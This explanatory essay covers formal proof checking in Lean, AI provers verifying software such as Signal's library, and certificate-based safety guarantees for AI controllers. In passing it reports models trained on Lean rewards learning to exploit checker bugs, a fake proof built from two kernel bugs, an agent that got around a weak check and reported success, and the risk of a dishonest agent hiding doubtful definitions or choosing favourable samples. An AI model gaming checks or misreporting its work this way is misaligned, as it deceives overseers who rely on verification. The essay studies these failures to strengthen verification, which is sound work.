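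Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-written proof will pass comparator, attract the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and still take them 48 hours or more to expose as flawed. Max expects this to happen, mainly because AI developers use Lean to train their models. Training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof also rewards it for exploiting bugs in Lean, and models trained this way have often learned to cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he bet against Max because an exploit has to pass through the export, where Lean programmers can inspect it safely and in many different ways, and because exploits tend to be brittle. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof produces an error when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code.

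### Why a proof about the checker doesn't settle the matter

One answer to such bugs is to prove that the checker has none. The paper *Lean4Lean* (2024) lists three ways to guard against errors in a proof assistant: testing, writing a second checker independently, and formal verification. Testing helps least, because soundness bugs are rare and ordinary files seldom trigger them. The lean4lean project has proved parts of its checker correct, and that work uncovered one soundness bug. But as of January 2026, nobody had formalised a proof that Lean's logic is sound, according to the description of the POPL talk *Lean4Lean* (2026).

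According to Mint, the joint statement also says that con-leche and con-ron have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO says the same of nanoda, but Mint's account of the statement does not. These proofs would rule out programming errors like the ones from July, but they can't remove every assumption, because of a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In other words, it cannot prove that it never leads to a contradiction. The consequence for checkers takes a few steps:

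1. Suppose someone uses only Lean's usual logic and axioms to prove that a certain checker never accepts a proof of a contradiction.
2. The checker accepts every valid Lean proof, since that is its job.
3. If Lean's logic led to a contradiction, someone could write out the derivation, and the checker would accept it.
4. So the proof about the checker also shows that Lean's logic never leads to a contradiction.
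5. By Gödel's theorem, Lean's logic can prove this only if it is in fact inconsistent, and then it can prove anything at all, so the proof would be worthless.

A soundness proof for such a checker must therefore either assume a stronger theory than Lean's or claim only that the checker follows Lean's rules, which leaves open whether those rules are consistent. Mathematicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory stays consistent when one adds certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. Few of them expect these sets to cause a contradiction, but their confidence comes from decades of work without finding one rather than from a proof.

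The trusted base also includes the checker used on the soundness proof, the compiler and the hardware. Since con-leche is written in Lean, a fault in Lean's compiler could invalidate the guarantee its soundness proof provides.

### What several checkers add

Running several checkers reduces the need to trust any one of them. If a particular false proof had a one in a thousand chance of getting past each checker, and the checkers failed independently, it would have a one in a million chance of getting past two. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes this argument informally, saying that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another.

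The numbers above are too optimistic when the prover is hostile, because it can look for a pair of bugs that work together, as the Collatz disproof showed. Checkers may also share code. The official kernel's bug also affected lean4lean, which had copied the kernel's treatment of the relevant part of the logic, so running both gave no extra protection against that bug. But de Moura still considers independent checkers effective, since the fake proof needed two distinct bugs and worked only against an outdated version of nanoda. Later release notes in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* support his view, describing further kernel bugs that could get through comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

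Writing checkers in different programming languages also helps, because the languages rely on different compilers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for Lean checkers, lists some in C++, Rust, Haskell, C# and TeX. A fault in the C++ compiler might corrupt the official kernel but would be unlikely to corrupt the Haskell checker in the same way. Similarly, a random memory error on one machine won't recur on dozens of others. Deliberate attacks on hardware are harder to exclude. Max mentions Rowhammer, a technique that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells.

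Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is nearly right, but it leaves out that the checkers share Lean's logic and the statement being proved. If either were wrong, even flawless checkers would accept the proof. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at about zero. This seems fair, since mathematicians trust the logic and experts had reviewed the statement.

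### Why the Riemann Hypothesis is an easy case

Most of the remaining doubt about a formal proof is usually about whether it proves the intended statement. On the day the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was announced, the mathematician James Maynard, still "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result, warned that people have to make sure a Lean proof is "proving the thing that you want it to be proving". This was unusually easy to check for the Riemann Hypothesis. The statement is one line long, mathematicians had studied its meaning for more than 160 years, and other people had written the Lean version before Alpöge and Claude began. Alpöge couldn't have changed it to suit his proof without someone noticing.

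Two other recent results show how much this helped. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem with a paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper, although Hansen thinks it does solve the problem. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's Yang–Mills result proves a weak form of existence that the official problem description explicitly excludes. No kernel could have caught either problem, because both disputes are about how the formal theorem relates to something written in English.

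The hypothesis is also an extreme case of a short statement with an enormous proof, and few theorems about AI systems are likely to have such a large difference in length between the two. For example, a proof that an AI agent can't escape its sandbox needs a statement that describes the sandbox, the operating system and what counts as an escape. Nobody will have agreed on that statement decades in advance, and the company that wants the proof may well have to write the statement itself.

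A famous problem attracts volunteers as well. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the code, and specialists had run several checkers on it and published the results. A company could automate much of this checking for its own proofs, since the tools are available and run quickly. It would have much more trouble finding outside experts willing to read the definitions.

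## What AI provers can now do for mathematics and software

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows that an AI system can produce one enormous proof. The case for putting AI labour into proofs depends on a steady supply of proofs about software rather than pure mathematics. Until recently, these cost so much that hardly anyone wrote them. The cost fell sharply in 2026, and the largest result so far concerns the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal.

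### How a prover works with the checker

AI provers rarely get a long proof right at the first attempt. They work in a loop:

1. The model reads the statement and proposes a proof.
2. Lean compiles the proof and returns an error for each step that fails, together with whatever is still unproved at that point.
3. The model changes the proof and submits it again.
4. When Lean accepts the proof, the system stores it, and later proofs can cite the theorem.

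Suppose a program returns the largest number in a list. Its specification is that the result belongs to the list and that no number in the list is larger. The model tries induction on the length of the list. Lean accepts the step from a shorter list to a longer one, but for the empty list it reports an unproved goal, that the result belongs to the list. This can't be proved because the empty list has no members. The specification should have required at least one number. Adding this condition is harmless here, but it changes the statement being proved, so a person ought to see it.

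*Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes such a loop in research. Agents built on Claude and GPT models translated statements from published papers into Lean, used the compiler's messages to correct them, and broke the proofs into intermediate claims. Where they could, they first tested numbers to look for a counterexample, which is much faster than spending hours trying to prove a false claim.

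The loop can also train the model. Google DeepMind (2024) built AlphaProof by combining a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go by reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat choices that earned a reward. AlphaProof earns a reward when Lean accepts its proof, much as a chess program earns one by winning. People have written few formal proofs for a model to imitate, but this method lets it learn from as many of its own attempts as its developers can pay for, because Lean can check them all. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, DeepMind's entry scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. A later system, AlphaProof Nexus, has resolved long-standing open problems without human help, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough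 on machine-verified proofs of open problems*.

This training rewards only validity. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that formal code can still be sloppy, and that this is a problem for anyone who hopes to build superintelligence by using formal proofs to reinforce good reasoning. Lean accepts both an elegant proof of an important theorem and a bloated proof of one that nobody needs. So a model trained this way may become excellent at proving what it is given without getting better at judging which statements are worth proving.

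### What verified software used to cost

The standard examples of verified software were long seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another), and CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C with a proof that the compiled program does what the source code prescribes. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives the effort as twenty person-years for seL4 and six for CompCert. The verified version of seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code. If a person-year costs $150,000, the proof cost at least $300 a line, which few companies would pay for ordinary software.

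In November 2026, *CompCert4Lean* reported that coding agents working in parallel had moved the CompCert compiler into Lean in six weeks. The agents had the original definitions and proofs to follow, so six weeks is not an estimate of the time needed to verify a new compiler. In *lf-lean*, Theorem Labs reported that its AI system had translated all 1,276 formal statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* into Lean from Rocq, another proof assistant. By the company's figures, this took about two person-days of human effort and would have taken about 2.75 person-years by hand.

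Theorem Labs saved so much human time partly because its staff could define a correct translation once and apply that definition to every task in the class. Most new software needs its own specification, so it is a harder test of AI provers.

### Scores on short programs

Benchmarks for software verification measure how often a prover can prove that a program meets its specification. In some, the prover must also write the program. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (October 2026) tested a prover called EasyProver on four existing benchmarks and on AEGIS, a new set of statements. *VeriBase* (November 2026) tested the general-purpose language model DeepSeek V4 Pro on programming exercises translated into Lean. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports the company's own scores for its product.

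| Tasks | Prover | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | EasyProver | 189 of 189 | *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* |
| AlgoVeri | EasyProver | 77 of 77 | Same |
| NTP4VC | EasyProver | 597 of 600, including 9 statements it proved false | Same |
| CLEVER | EasyProver | 113 of 143 | Same |
| AEGIS | EasyProver | 31% to 84%, depending on the type of specification | Same |
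| Programming exercises | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,835 of 4,191 | *VeriBase* |
| VERINA | Aleph | 100% | Logical Intelligence (vendor's figure) |
| 100 tasks from real-world software | Aleph | 94% | Logical Intelligence (vendor's figure) |

VERINA no longer distinguishes between the best provers. Logical Intelligence reports 96.8% on it for Aristotle, a rival prover from Harmonic. Scores on the 100 real-world tasks are much further apart: 94% for Aleph, 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Vendors tend to publish the comparisons they win, so the ranking is less informative than the finding that provers still differ widely on real software after their scores on short exercises have converged.

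The AEGIS results are also evidence against treating a 100% score on VERINA as general mastery. The scores may differ because older benchmarks have leaked into training data. A memorised proof is still valid, but a high score earned by memorisation is weak evidence of how a prover would do on new code. Another possible reason is that the new specifications are harder.

In each of the nine refutations on NTP4VC, the benchmark asked for a proof of a false statement, and the prover showed that it was false. A prover can therefore also help find specifications that a program doesn't meet, although this won't catch a specification that is true but too weak.

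Accepted proofs can also make later work easier without further training. *VeriBase* generalises the programs and proofs that its agents produce and keeps those that recur at least three times, building a library of 1,609 pieces of code and 3,239 theorems. For example, the library includes a test for whether a list is a palindrome, along with theorems about the test that a prover can later cite instead of proving them again. The pipeline also checks each library for missing proofs and new axioms.

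### Proofs about working code

Cryptography has attracted much of the recent work, because a small mistake can expose everyone's data and because published standards describe exactly what the code should compute. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), a tool called Aeneas translates code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where agents prove that it meets its specification. They produced about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of the proofs. The paper's estimated average cost is a few dollars per line of Rust, with large differences between algorithms and models.

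That is roughly a hundredth of the figure for seL4, but the comparison favours the agents. The seL4 team had to develop much of its method along the way, and a kernel that manages shared memory is harder to verify than a routine that turns one string of bytes into another. Even if correcting for this raised the agents' figure fivefold, the fall in cost would still be very large.

The agents mostly wrote short proofs. Proofs under 100 lines make up more than half the volume, and only 14 exceed 500 lines. Readers can skip most of the 5,100 statements, because these are intermediate steps towards the few theorems that describe what the library does. Line count is a poor measure of progress, however, because the agents' proofs are wordier than human ones, according to the paper.

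Other projects report very different savings. The Lean (2026) project's slides for a June 2026 talk describe the verification of the borrow checker for Move, a programming language. A borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data in unsafe ways. The work took 27 working days, about four times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) used agents to write and verify security software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for proof. The software had to meet 49,280 proof obligations, which are individual statements that a tool derives from the code. The paper estimates that verification by hand would cost 20 to 40 times as much as the human supervision did, whereas the ratio for the textbook translation was about 350.

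In each case, the people who used the AI systems estimated how long the work would have taken without them, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the projects differ in language, tools and task, and the estimated time savings were large in all of them. The projects also relied mainly on general-purpose models, which supports the premise that proving ability grows with general capability and makes Dalrymple's 2025 decision not to fund a dedicated team to develop that ability look sound.

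### The Signal proof

Signal's protocol protects messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. On 10 November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had used AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, to verify the protocol's core protections. The proof is about libsignal, the software library that implements the protocol.

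Most verification of cryptographic protocols covers only the design. DeepMind's proof covers the compiled library, the instructions that the processor executes, so it does not rely on the compiler being correct. If the compiler had introduced a security flaw, the flaw would be in those instructions and the proof would fail.

*Tom's Hardware* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the main stages:

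1. The team set the scope and wrote instructions for the agents' various jobs, such as writing specifications and writing proofs.
2. Agents described the machine in Lean. They defined what each instruction of a 64-bit Arm processor does, how memory works and how a Linux process runs.
3. Researchers worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The mathematical reasoning about the protocol came to about 1.2 million lines of Lean.
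4. Agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model wrote another 5.3 million lines to prove that the compiled instructions match the specifications.
5. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine.

DeepMind says all this took four weeks. The two batches of Lean code total 6.5 million lines. The summary attached to DeepMind's web page gives "over three million", perhaps because it counts only part of the code. The theorem is equally strong whichever count is right.

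The specifications cover two parts of the protocol. The first, called PQXDH, lets two people agree on a shared secret even when one of them is offline. The second, the Triple Ratchet, keeps changing the keys during the conversation. If a thief copies the current keys from Alice's phone on Tuesday, he can't use them to work out the keys that protected Monday's messages. Wednesday's messages are also safe once the two phones have exchanged fresh secrets that the thief hasn't seen. The protocol can't help if the thief keeps control of the phone, because he then sees the fresh secrets too.

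A proof of security would mean little if the system could also produce one for insecure code, so DeepMind restored two real bugs, which Signal had already fixed, in an isolated copy of the code. Both times AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is better evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the prover had stopped searching. Two known bugs are a small sample, and they can't show whether the specifications would cover a kind of attack that nobody thought of. The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the code it covered.

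The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* notes that DeepMind's four weeks of work built on earlier formal verification by the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the app. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, which relays a report in Wired, says DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents made the proof cheap as well as fast. The few dollars per line for Rust code is therefore better evidence on price than the Signal proof, which is more useful for judging how large and deep a proof AI can produce.

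Deriving the statements that must be proved about a program is a basic step, but in June, slides from Lean still said that doing this inside a proof assistant had not scaled to large programs. DeepMind has now done it for one widely used library. Swarat Chaudhuri, a DeepMind researcher, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

### What the Signal proof takes for granted

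According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the result rests on about 26,000 lines that people must trust, made up of specifications and the description of the machine. That is 0.4% of the total, but the percentage is a poor measure of the reviewing work, since it would halve if the agents had written a proof twice as long and people would still have as much to read. At 50 lines a page, they would have 520 pages to check, and a mistake on any page might matter. A group of experts can review that much for software as important as Signal's, but few organisations would do it for every program they run.

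The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- The low-level cryptographic components work as described. The proof represents them by contracts, which state what each component does, and does not prove those contracts.
- Certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For example, PQXDH's guarantee that both people are who they claim to be still relies on a classical assumption, which a future quantum computer might defeat.
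- The Lean description of the processor and of Linux is accurate. The proof covers one build, for 64-bit Arm processors under Linux, so it doesn't automatically apply to other builds.
- Lean's checker is sound, as in any Lean proof.

Much of what users would call Signal lies outside the theorem. As *Tom's Hardware* points out, the proof probably wouldn't catch malicious code added to the app to copy people's messages. That code could read the messages on the phone, where they have to be readable. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, adds that the proof doesn't rule out crashes or memory leaks in the library. He is a blogger commenting on the announcement, but he is right that proving the code has certain security properties is much less than proving it has no bugs.

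The audit that flagged 1% of the codebase also deserves some caution, because Lean checks whether each proof is valid but not whether an agent is right about which definitions look doubtful. If people examined only what the agents flagged, a mistaken or dishonest agent could let a bad definition through by leaving it off the list. DeepMind's experts limited this danger by reviewing every specification regardless. A program can also list every definition that the final theorem relies on, so reviewers don't have to let an AI system decide what they read.

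### Human effort moves to definitions

DeepMind's team found that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The team spent most of its effort on specifications, even though proofs make up almost all of the 6.5 million lines.

Smaller projects had the same problem. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean*, an AI system wrote a protocol that computed the secret key from Alice's and Bob's key strings combined. Neither had access to both strings, so nobody could have carried out the protocol. The definition was valid mathematics, so Lean accepted it. According to the paper, human and AI review caught such errors.

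*The Prover Is the Judge* reports defects that proof did not catch. An encoder for a scheme meant to resist quantum computers worked for only one set of parameters, and a key derivation with a transposition error met every proof obligation. In another failure, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

*Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes proofs about a C library for ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. One group of theorems connects the C code, which works on actual blocks of memory, to mathematical functions close to that code. Another group shows that those functions agree with a model derived from the published standard. The second group alone would prove nothing about the C code. AI agents built most of these links, but the requirements still needed human input. The theorem about signing also assumes, among other conditions,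 that the computation succeeds before a counter in the program overflows and restarts from zero.

AI systems can also draft specifications, as they did for Signal. Chaudhuri objects to letting them supply both the goals and the proofs, because they would then be taking tests they had written themselves. He proposes instead that AI systems do much of the drafting and experts decide whether a draft matches what they intend.

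### Why cheap proofs don't settle the question for alignment

All these successes involve systems with clear semantics, meaning there is an exact account of what each step does. Arm publishes what its instructions do, and a programming language has rules. Cryptographers have spent decades precisely defining secrecy and authentication, so DeepMind's experts could start from goals that the field largely agrees on. Alignment research has no similarly settled definition of honesty, or of an AI system that doesn't try to escape human control. None of the theorems is about what a language model will do, and proving things about neural networks has its own difficulties.

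This work still has some overlap with safety, because an AI company depends on ordinary software to encrypt its models, restrict its agents' access to files and record their actions. The results on cryptographic libraries suggest that agents could affordably verify many of these components if someone can specify what they should do. If verifying such code also cost a few dollars per line, a 10,000-line component would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is little for a company that trains frontier models.

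Falling costs both strengthen and weaken the case for putting most AI labour into proofs. They make each proof better value, but they also reduce the labour needed to prove a fixed list of specifications. Unless people can write and review new specifications fast enough to keep up, the agents will run out of statements to prove sooner, and more of their labour will be free for other work.

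## How a safety guarantee is built from a world model, a specification and a verifier

The Signal theorem is about what software computes. An AI system that runs pumps or a power grid needs a theorem about outcomes, like the one about the water tank. Outcomes are often partly random, so the theorem usually must bound the probability of harm. Guaranteed Safe AI is a framework for producing such bounds.

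In a small example, an AI system controls the pumps in a flood basin that fills with storm water. A gauge runs from 0, where the basin is empty and the pumps shut down safely, to 10, where the basin overflows. The water now stands at 2, and the town accepts at most a 5% chance that the basin overflows before it is empty.

### The claim to prove

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a verifier derives from a world model and a specification. They add three conditions:

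- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, which people should ideally decide together.
- The verifier's guarantee is that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allows too much rather than too little.

In its simplest form, the guarantee is one inequality:

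```
P(φ is violated when policy π runs in world model M) ≤ ε
```

The policy π is the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions. In the example, it runs the pumps at full power until the basin is empty. The specification φ is that the water never reaches 10, and ε is the town's 5%. The world model M describes how the water level changes. In any minute at full power, the water rises one mark with probability 0.4 and falls one mark with probability 0.6. At half power, both probabilities are 0.5. These probabilities don't depend on what happened in earlier minutes.

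In the framework's formal version, M gives a set of probability distributions for each state and action instead of one. Like the water tank's "at most 3 degrees", this covers cases where the engineers know only a range. If they knew only that the chance of a rise at full power is at most 0.4, the inequality would have to hold for every probability from 0 to 0.4.

The specification can also be much more complicated than "never reaches 10". In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple gives the example of a limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Under this rule, a flood that would have happened even with the pumps off doesn't count against the AI. Checking such a rule requires a world model that describes what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, as well as what happens when it acts.

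The framework's examples vary a lot in how hard M and φ are to write. For an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust, M describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For one that screens orders for synthetic DNA, M has to connect molecular structures with disease. The specification for a medical AI includes the phrase "precisely diagnose diseases", which somebody would still have to turn into a formula.

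### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues assign each part a level based on how much safety it would provide if it worked. Two different parts with the same level number aren't necessarily equally strong.

| Grade | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges follow their intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
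| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited, tractable properties | Test templates with randomised content |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks interpret some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
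| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formulas that AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, looking first where failures seem likely |
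| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at grade 8 or above. Verifiers at grades 6 and 7 give an estimate that eventually becomes exact, but nobody can tell how far off it is when the system goes into use. Although grade 10 is higher, they consider grade 9 enough for formal proofs because people can read the checker instead of the proof. A grade 9 guarantee for the basin can be built from a grade 3 specification and, if experts have audited the probabilities, a grade 3 world model.

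The grades don't account for how likely anyone is to achieve them. A specification that captures everything people want would be safer than a hand-written rule about water, but nobody knows how to write one. One system can also mix grades, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it. Dalrymple's original programme aimed for world models at grades 2 to 4 and verifiers at grades 7 to 9.

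If a safety guarantee rests on sampling, an untrusted AI system could cheat by choosing samples that make the policy look safe. To prevent this, Dalrymple's thesis proposes that the system take its random numbers from a public source that nobody can predict or control, and submit a record of the whole computation. A simple program can then confirm that the numbers match the source and that each step follows the rules. The result is still an estimate, but the AI system can't choose the samples behind it.

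### What the gatekeeper does

A gatekeeper decides whether a policy may run. For the basin, it would work like this:

1. Engineers, with AI help, write M and φ. People audit both, and the town sets ε.
2. The AI system proposes a policy and a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies the inequality.
3. The checker tests the certificate against the policy, M, φ and ε. The AI system can't change M, φ or ε, just as a programmer who sends proof-carrying code can't choose what the proof must show.
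4. If the certificate passes, the policy runs. If it fails, a simpler backup policy controls the pumps, and the AI system can try again. Where possible, the checker returns a case in which the certificate fails, which helps with the next attempt.
5. While the policy runs, a monitor compares the gauge readings with M. If it sees something that M excludes, it hands control to the backup.

Under M, the water can move at most one mark a minute. If the gauge goes from 2 to 4 in a minute, either the gauge is faulty or M is wrong, and either way the guarantee no longer applies. A run of rises is harder to judge because under M it is unlikely but not impossible. Six rises in a row have a probability of 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%, so a monitor that treats them as proof that M is wrong will sometimes raise a false alarm.

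The backup matters because switching an AI system off may itself be dangerous, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of the controller of a moving car. Dalrymple wants a backup with stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations, even if it does the job less well. For the basin, the backup might open a relief channel into nearby fields. It also needs enough time to work, and even a good backup may act too late if the monitor detects the bad model only when the water is at 9.

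The gatekeeper can also approve a policy for a limited time, which makes verification easier. Starting from 2, the basin can overflow within eight minutes only if the water rises every minute, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. An eight-minute permit therefore carries little risk of overflow before it expires, but the water may have reached 6 by then. If no policy meets the limit from 6, the backup has to take over from a worse position than it would have had at the start. So short permits help only if the specification also requires the system to end in a state that the backup can handle.

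The deployed software must also implement exactly the policy that passed verification. Dalrymple's thesis includes a stretch goal of building a tool that turns a verified neural network into a program, with high assurance that the program computes exactly the same function. Without such a tool, a valid certificate may apply to a slightly different controller from the one that runs the pumps.

### A certificate for the basin

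The certificate is a formula that assigns a number to each mark x on the gauge:

V(x) = 1.5^(x−10)

So V is 1 at the top mark, and each mark below has two-thirds of the value of the one above. At mark 2, V is 1.5⁻⁸, or about 0.039. The claim is that this number is an upper limit on the chance of an overflow from mark 2. The proof has five steps:

1. V is never negative, and V(10) = 1.
2. Suppose the water is at a mark x between 1 and 9, with the pumps at full power. With probability 0.4 the water rises and V becomes 1.5 × V(x). With probability 0.6 it falls and V becomes V(x) ÷ 1.5. The average is 0.4 × 1.5 × V(x) + 0.6 × V(x) ÷ 1.5 = 0.6 × V(x) + 0.4 × V(x) = V(x). So V doesn't change on average. At 0 and 10 the process has ended, so V doesn't change at all.
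3. Since no single minute changes the average, the average of V after any number of minutes is still V(2), or about 0.039.
4. Consider all the ways the first n minutes could go. Where the basin has overflowed, V is 1. Everywhere else, V is at least 0. The average of V is therefore at least the probability of an overflow within n minutes, so that probability is at most 0.039.
5. This holds for every n, however large. The chance that the basin *ever* overflows is therefore also at most 0.039, or about 3.9%.

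That is below the town's 5%, so the gatekeeper lets the policy run.

The same reasoning applies to gambling. If you start with 3.9 pence, play only fair games and can't go into debt, your chance of ever reaching a pound is at most 3.9%. If it were higher, you would make money on average, which is impossible when every game is fair.

A quantity is a supermartingale if its next value is, on average, no higher than its present one. V qualifies because its average stays the same. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) gives the general conditions a certificate must meet to prove that a system stays safe with probability at least p. The certificate must never be negative, must be at most 1 at the start, must be at least 1/(1−p) in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average. Dividing V by V(2) makes it 1 at the start and about 25.6 at the top, so it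 meets these conditions with p = 96.1%.

The true chance of an overflow is lower than 3.9%. For a problem this small, a standard formula gives it exactly:

| Water starts at | Limit from V | Exact chance of overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| 6 | 19.8% | 18.3% |
| 8 | 44.4% | 43.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The gap arises because step 4 treats V as 0 in every run without an overflow, although V is 0.017 even when the basin is empty. The exact chances are also a valid certificate and give a tighter limit. On harder problems, *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) found that a neural network used as a certificate can give a tighter limit than a linear formula, because it can follow the true probability more closely.

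### When the policy changes

Suppose the AI system proposes to save electricity by running the pumps at half power whenever the water is at mark 1, and submits the old V with the new policy. The check fails because V is 0.0260 at mark 1, but its average a minute later is now 0.0282.

The new policy is fine, with a 2.6% chance of overflow from mark 2, so a failed check doesn't show that a policy is dangerous. The AI system has to find a new certificate, and the exact overflow chances under the new policy would work as one.

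Some certificates cover every policy. One example is V(x) = x/10. On average, half power leaves it unchanged and full power lowers it by 0.02 a minute. So starting from mark 2, the chance of an overflow is at most 20%, however the AI system switches between the two settings, even if it is trying to flood the town. Mallik and Žikelić call a guarantee for all policies demonic and a guarantee for at least one policy angelic. A demonic guarantee is attractive when nobody understands how the AI system chooses, but here it is too weak to meet the 5% limit.

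Alternatively, the gatekeeper can check each action just before it happens. It could use the original V and block any pump setting that would make V rise on average. Whatever the AI system proposed, the chance of overflow would stay below 3.9%. With only two settings, full power is the only one the gatekeeper would allow, but a real controller would have many more permitted actions. Dalrymple's thesis suggests such checks for cases where verifying every situation in advance would take far too much computation.

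### Why checking is easy and finding is hard

A program can check V without information about how the AI system produced it. The program confirms that V is never negative and is 1 at the top, computes nine averages, and compares V(2) with the town's limit. It can use exact fractions, such as 256/6561 for V(2), so rounding can't hide an error.

A false certificate fails the same test. Suppose the AI system understates the risk by submitting 2^(x−10), which would put the chance of an overflow from mark 2 at 0.39%, when the true figure is 2.2%. At every mark from 1 to 9, the certificate's average value after a minute is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 ÷ 2 = 1.1 times its present value. The checker rejects it because its value rises on average.

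Finding V required guessing its form. If V grows by a factor of b at each mark, its average stays constant when 0.4b + 0.6/b = 1. The solutions are b = 1, which gives the useless limit of 100%, and b = 1.5. Values between these also work but give weaker limits than b = 1.5. For example, b = 1.2 gives a limit of 23% from mark 2.

Guesses like this rarely work for larger systems. Twenty connected basins with eleven marks each have more than 600 billion billion states. Nobody could store a number for each state, so the certificate has to be a formula, and that formula may not be simple. *VeRecycle* (2025) notes that working out a certificate by hand is especially hard when the system's behaviour is nonlinear or its policy is a neural network. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) adds that the usual computer methods, which search for a function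 that satisfies all the conditions, scale poorly to large state spaces.

Abate and colleagues propose deriving certificates from reinforcement learning, which already estimates the value of each state, meaning how much reward a policy will collect from there. They prove that, with a suitable reward and some further conditions, a simple formula turns these values into a certificate for a policy that meets its specification with probability 1. A separate check then tests whether the certificate meets the required conditions. Their experiments used a small grid world in which they could calculate the values exactly. In a large system the values would be approximate, so the certificate may fail the check, but any certificate that passes does meet the conditions.

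Other researchers train a neural network to be the certificate. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) trains the network on samples of how a system moves, then formally verifies it. The proof does not rely on the samples, which only help to find a candidate. In her rewrite of the programme thesis, Ammann describes neural certificates as a promising option where an ordinary proof may not be achievable, such as for a neural network that keeps a power grid stable.

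Checking also gets harder when a system's state can vary continuously, because no program can check every point. A common method is to check a grid of points and cover the gaps with a limit on how steeply the certificate can change. A steep certificate needs a fine grid, and in ten dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 1,024. Stricter guarantees need steeper certificates. For 99.9999% safety, the certificate has to rise from 1 at the start to a million in the unsafe states. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) use the certificate's logarithm, which rises only from 0 to about 14. They consistently verified neural-network policies at probabilities as high as 99.9999%. So checking a certificate is easy for the basin, but for a large continuous system it may only be easier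 than finding one.

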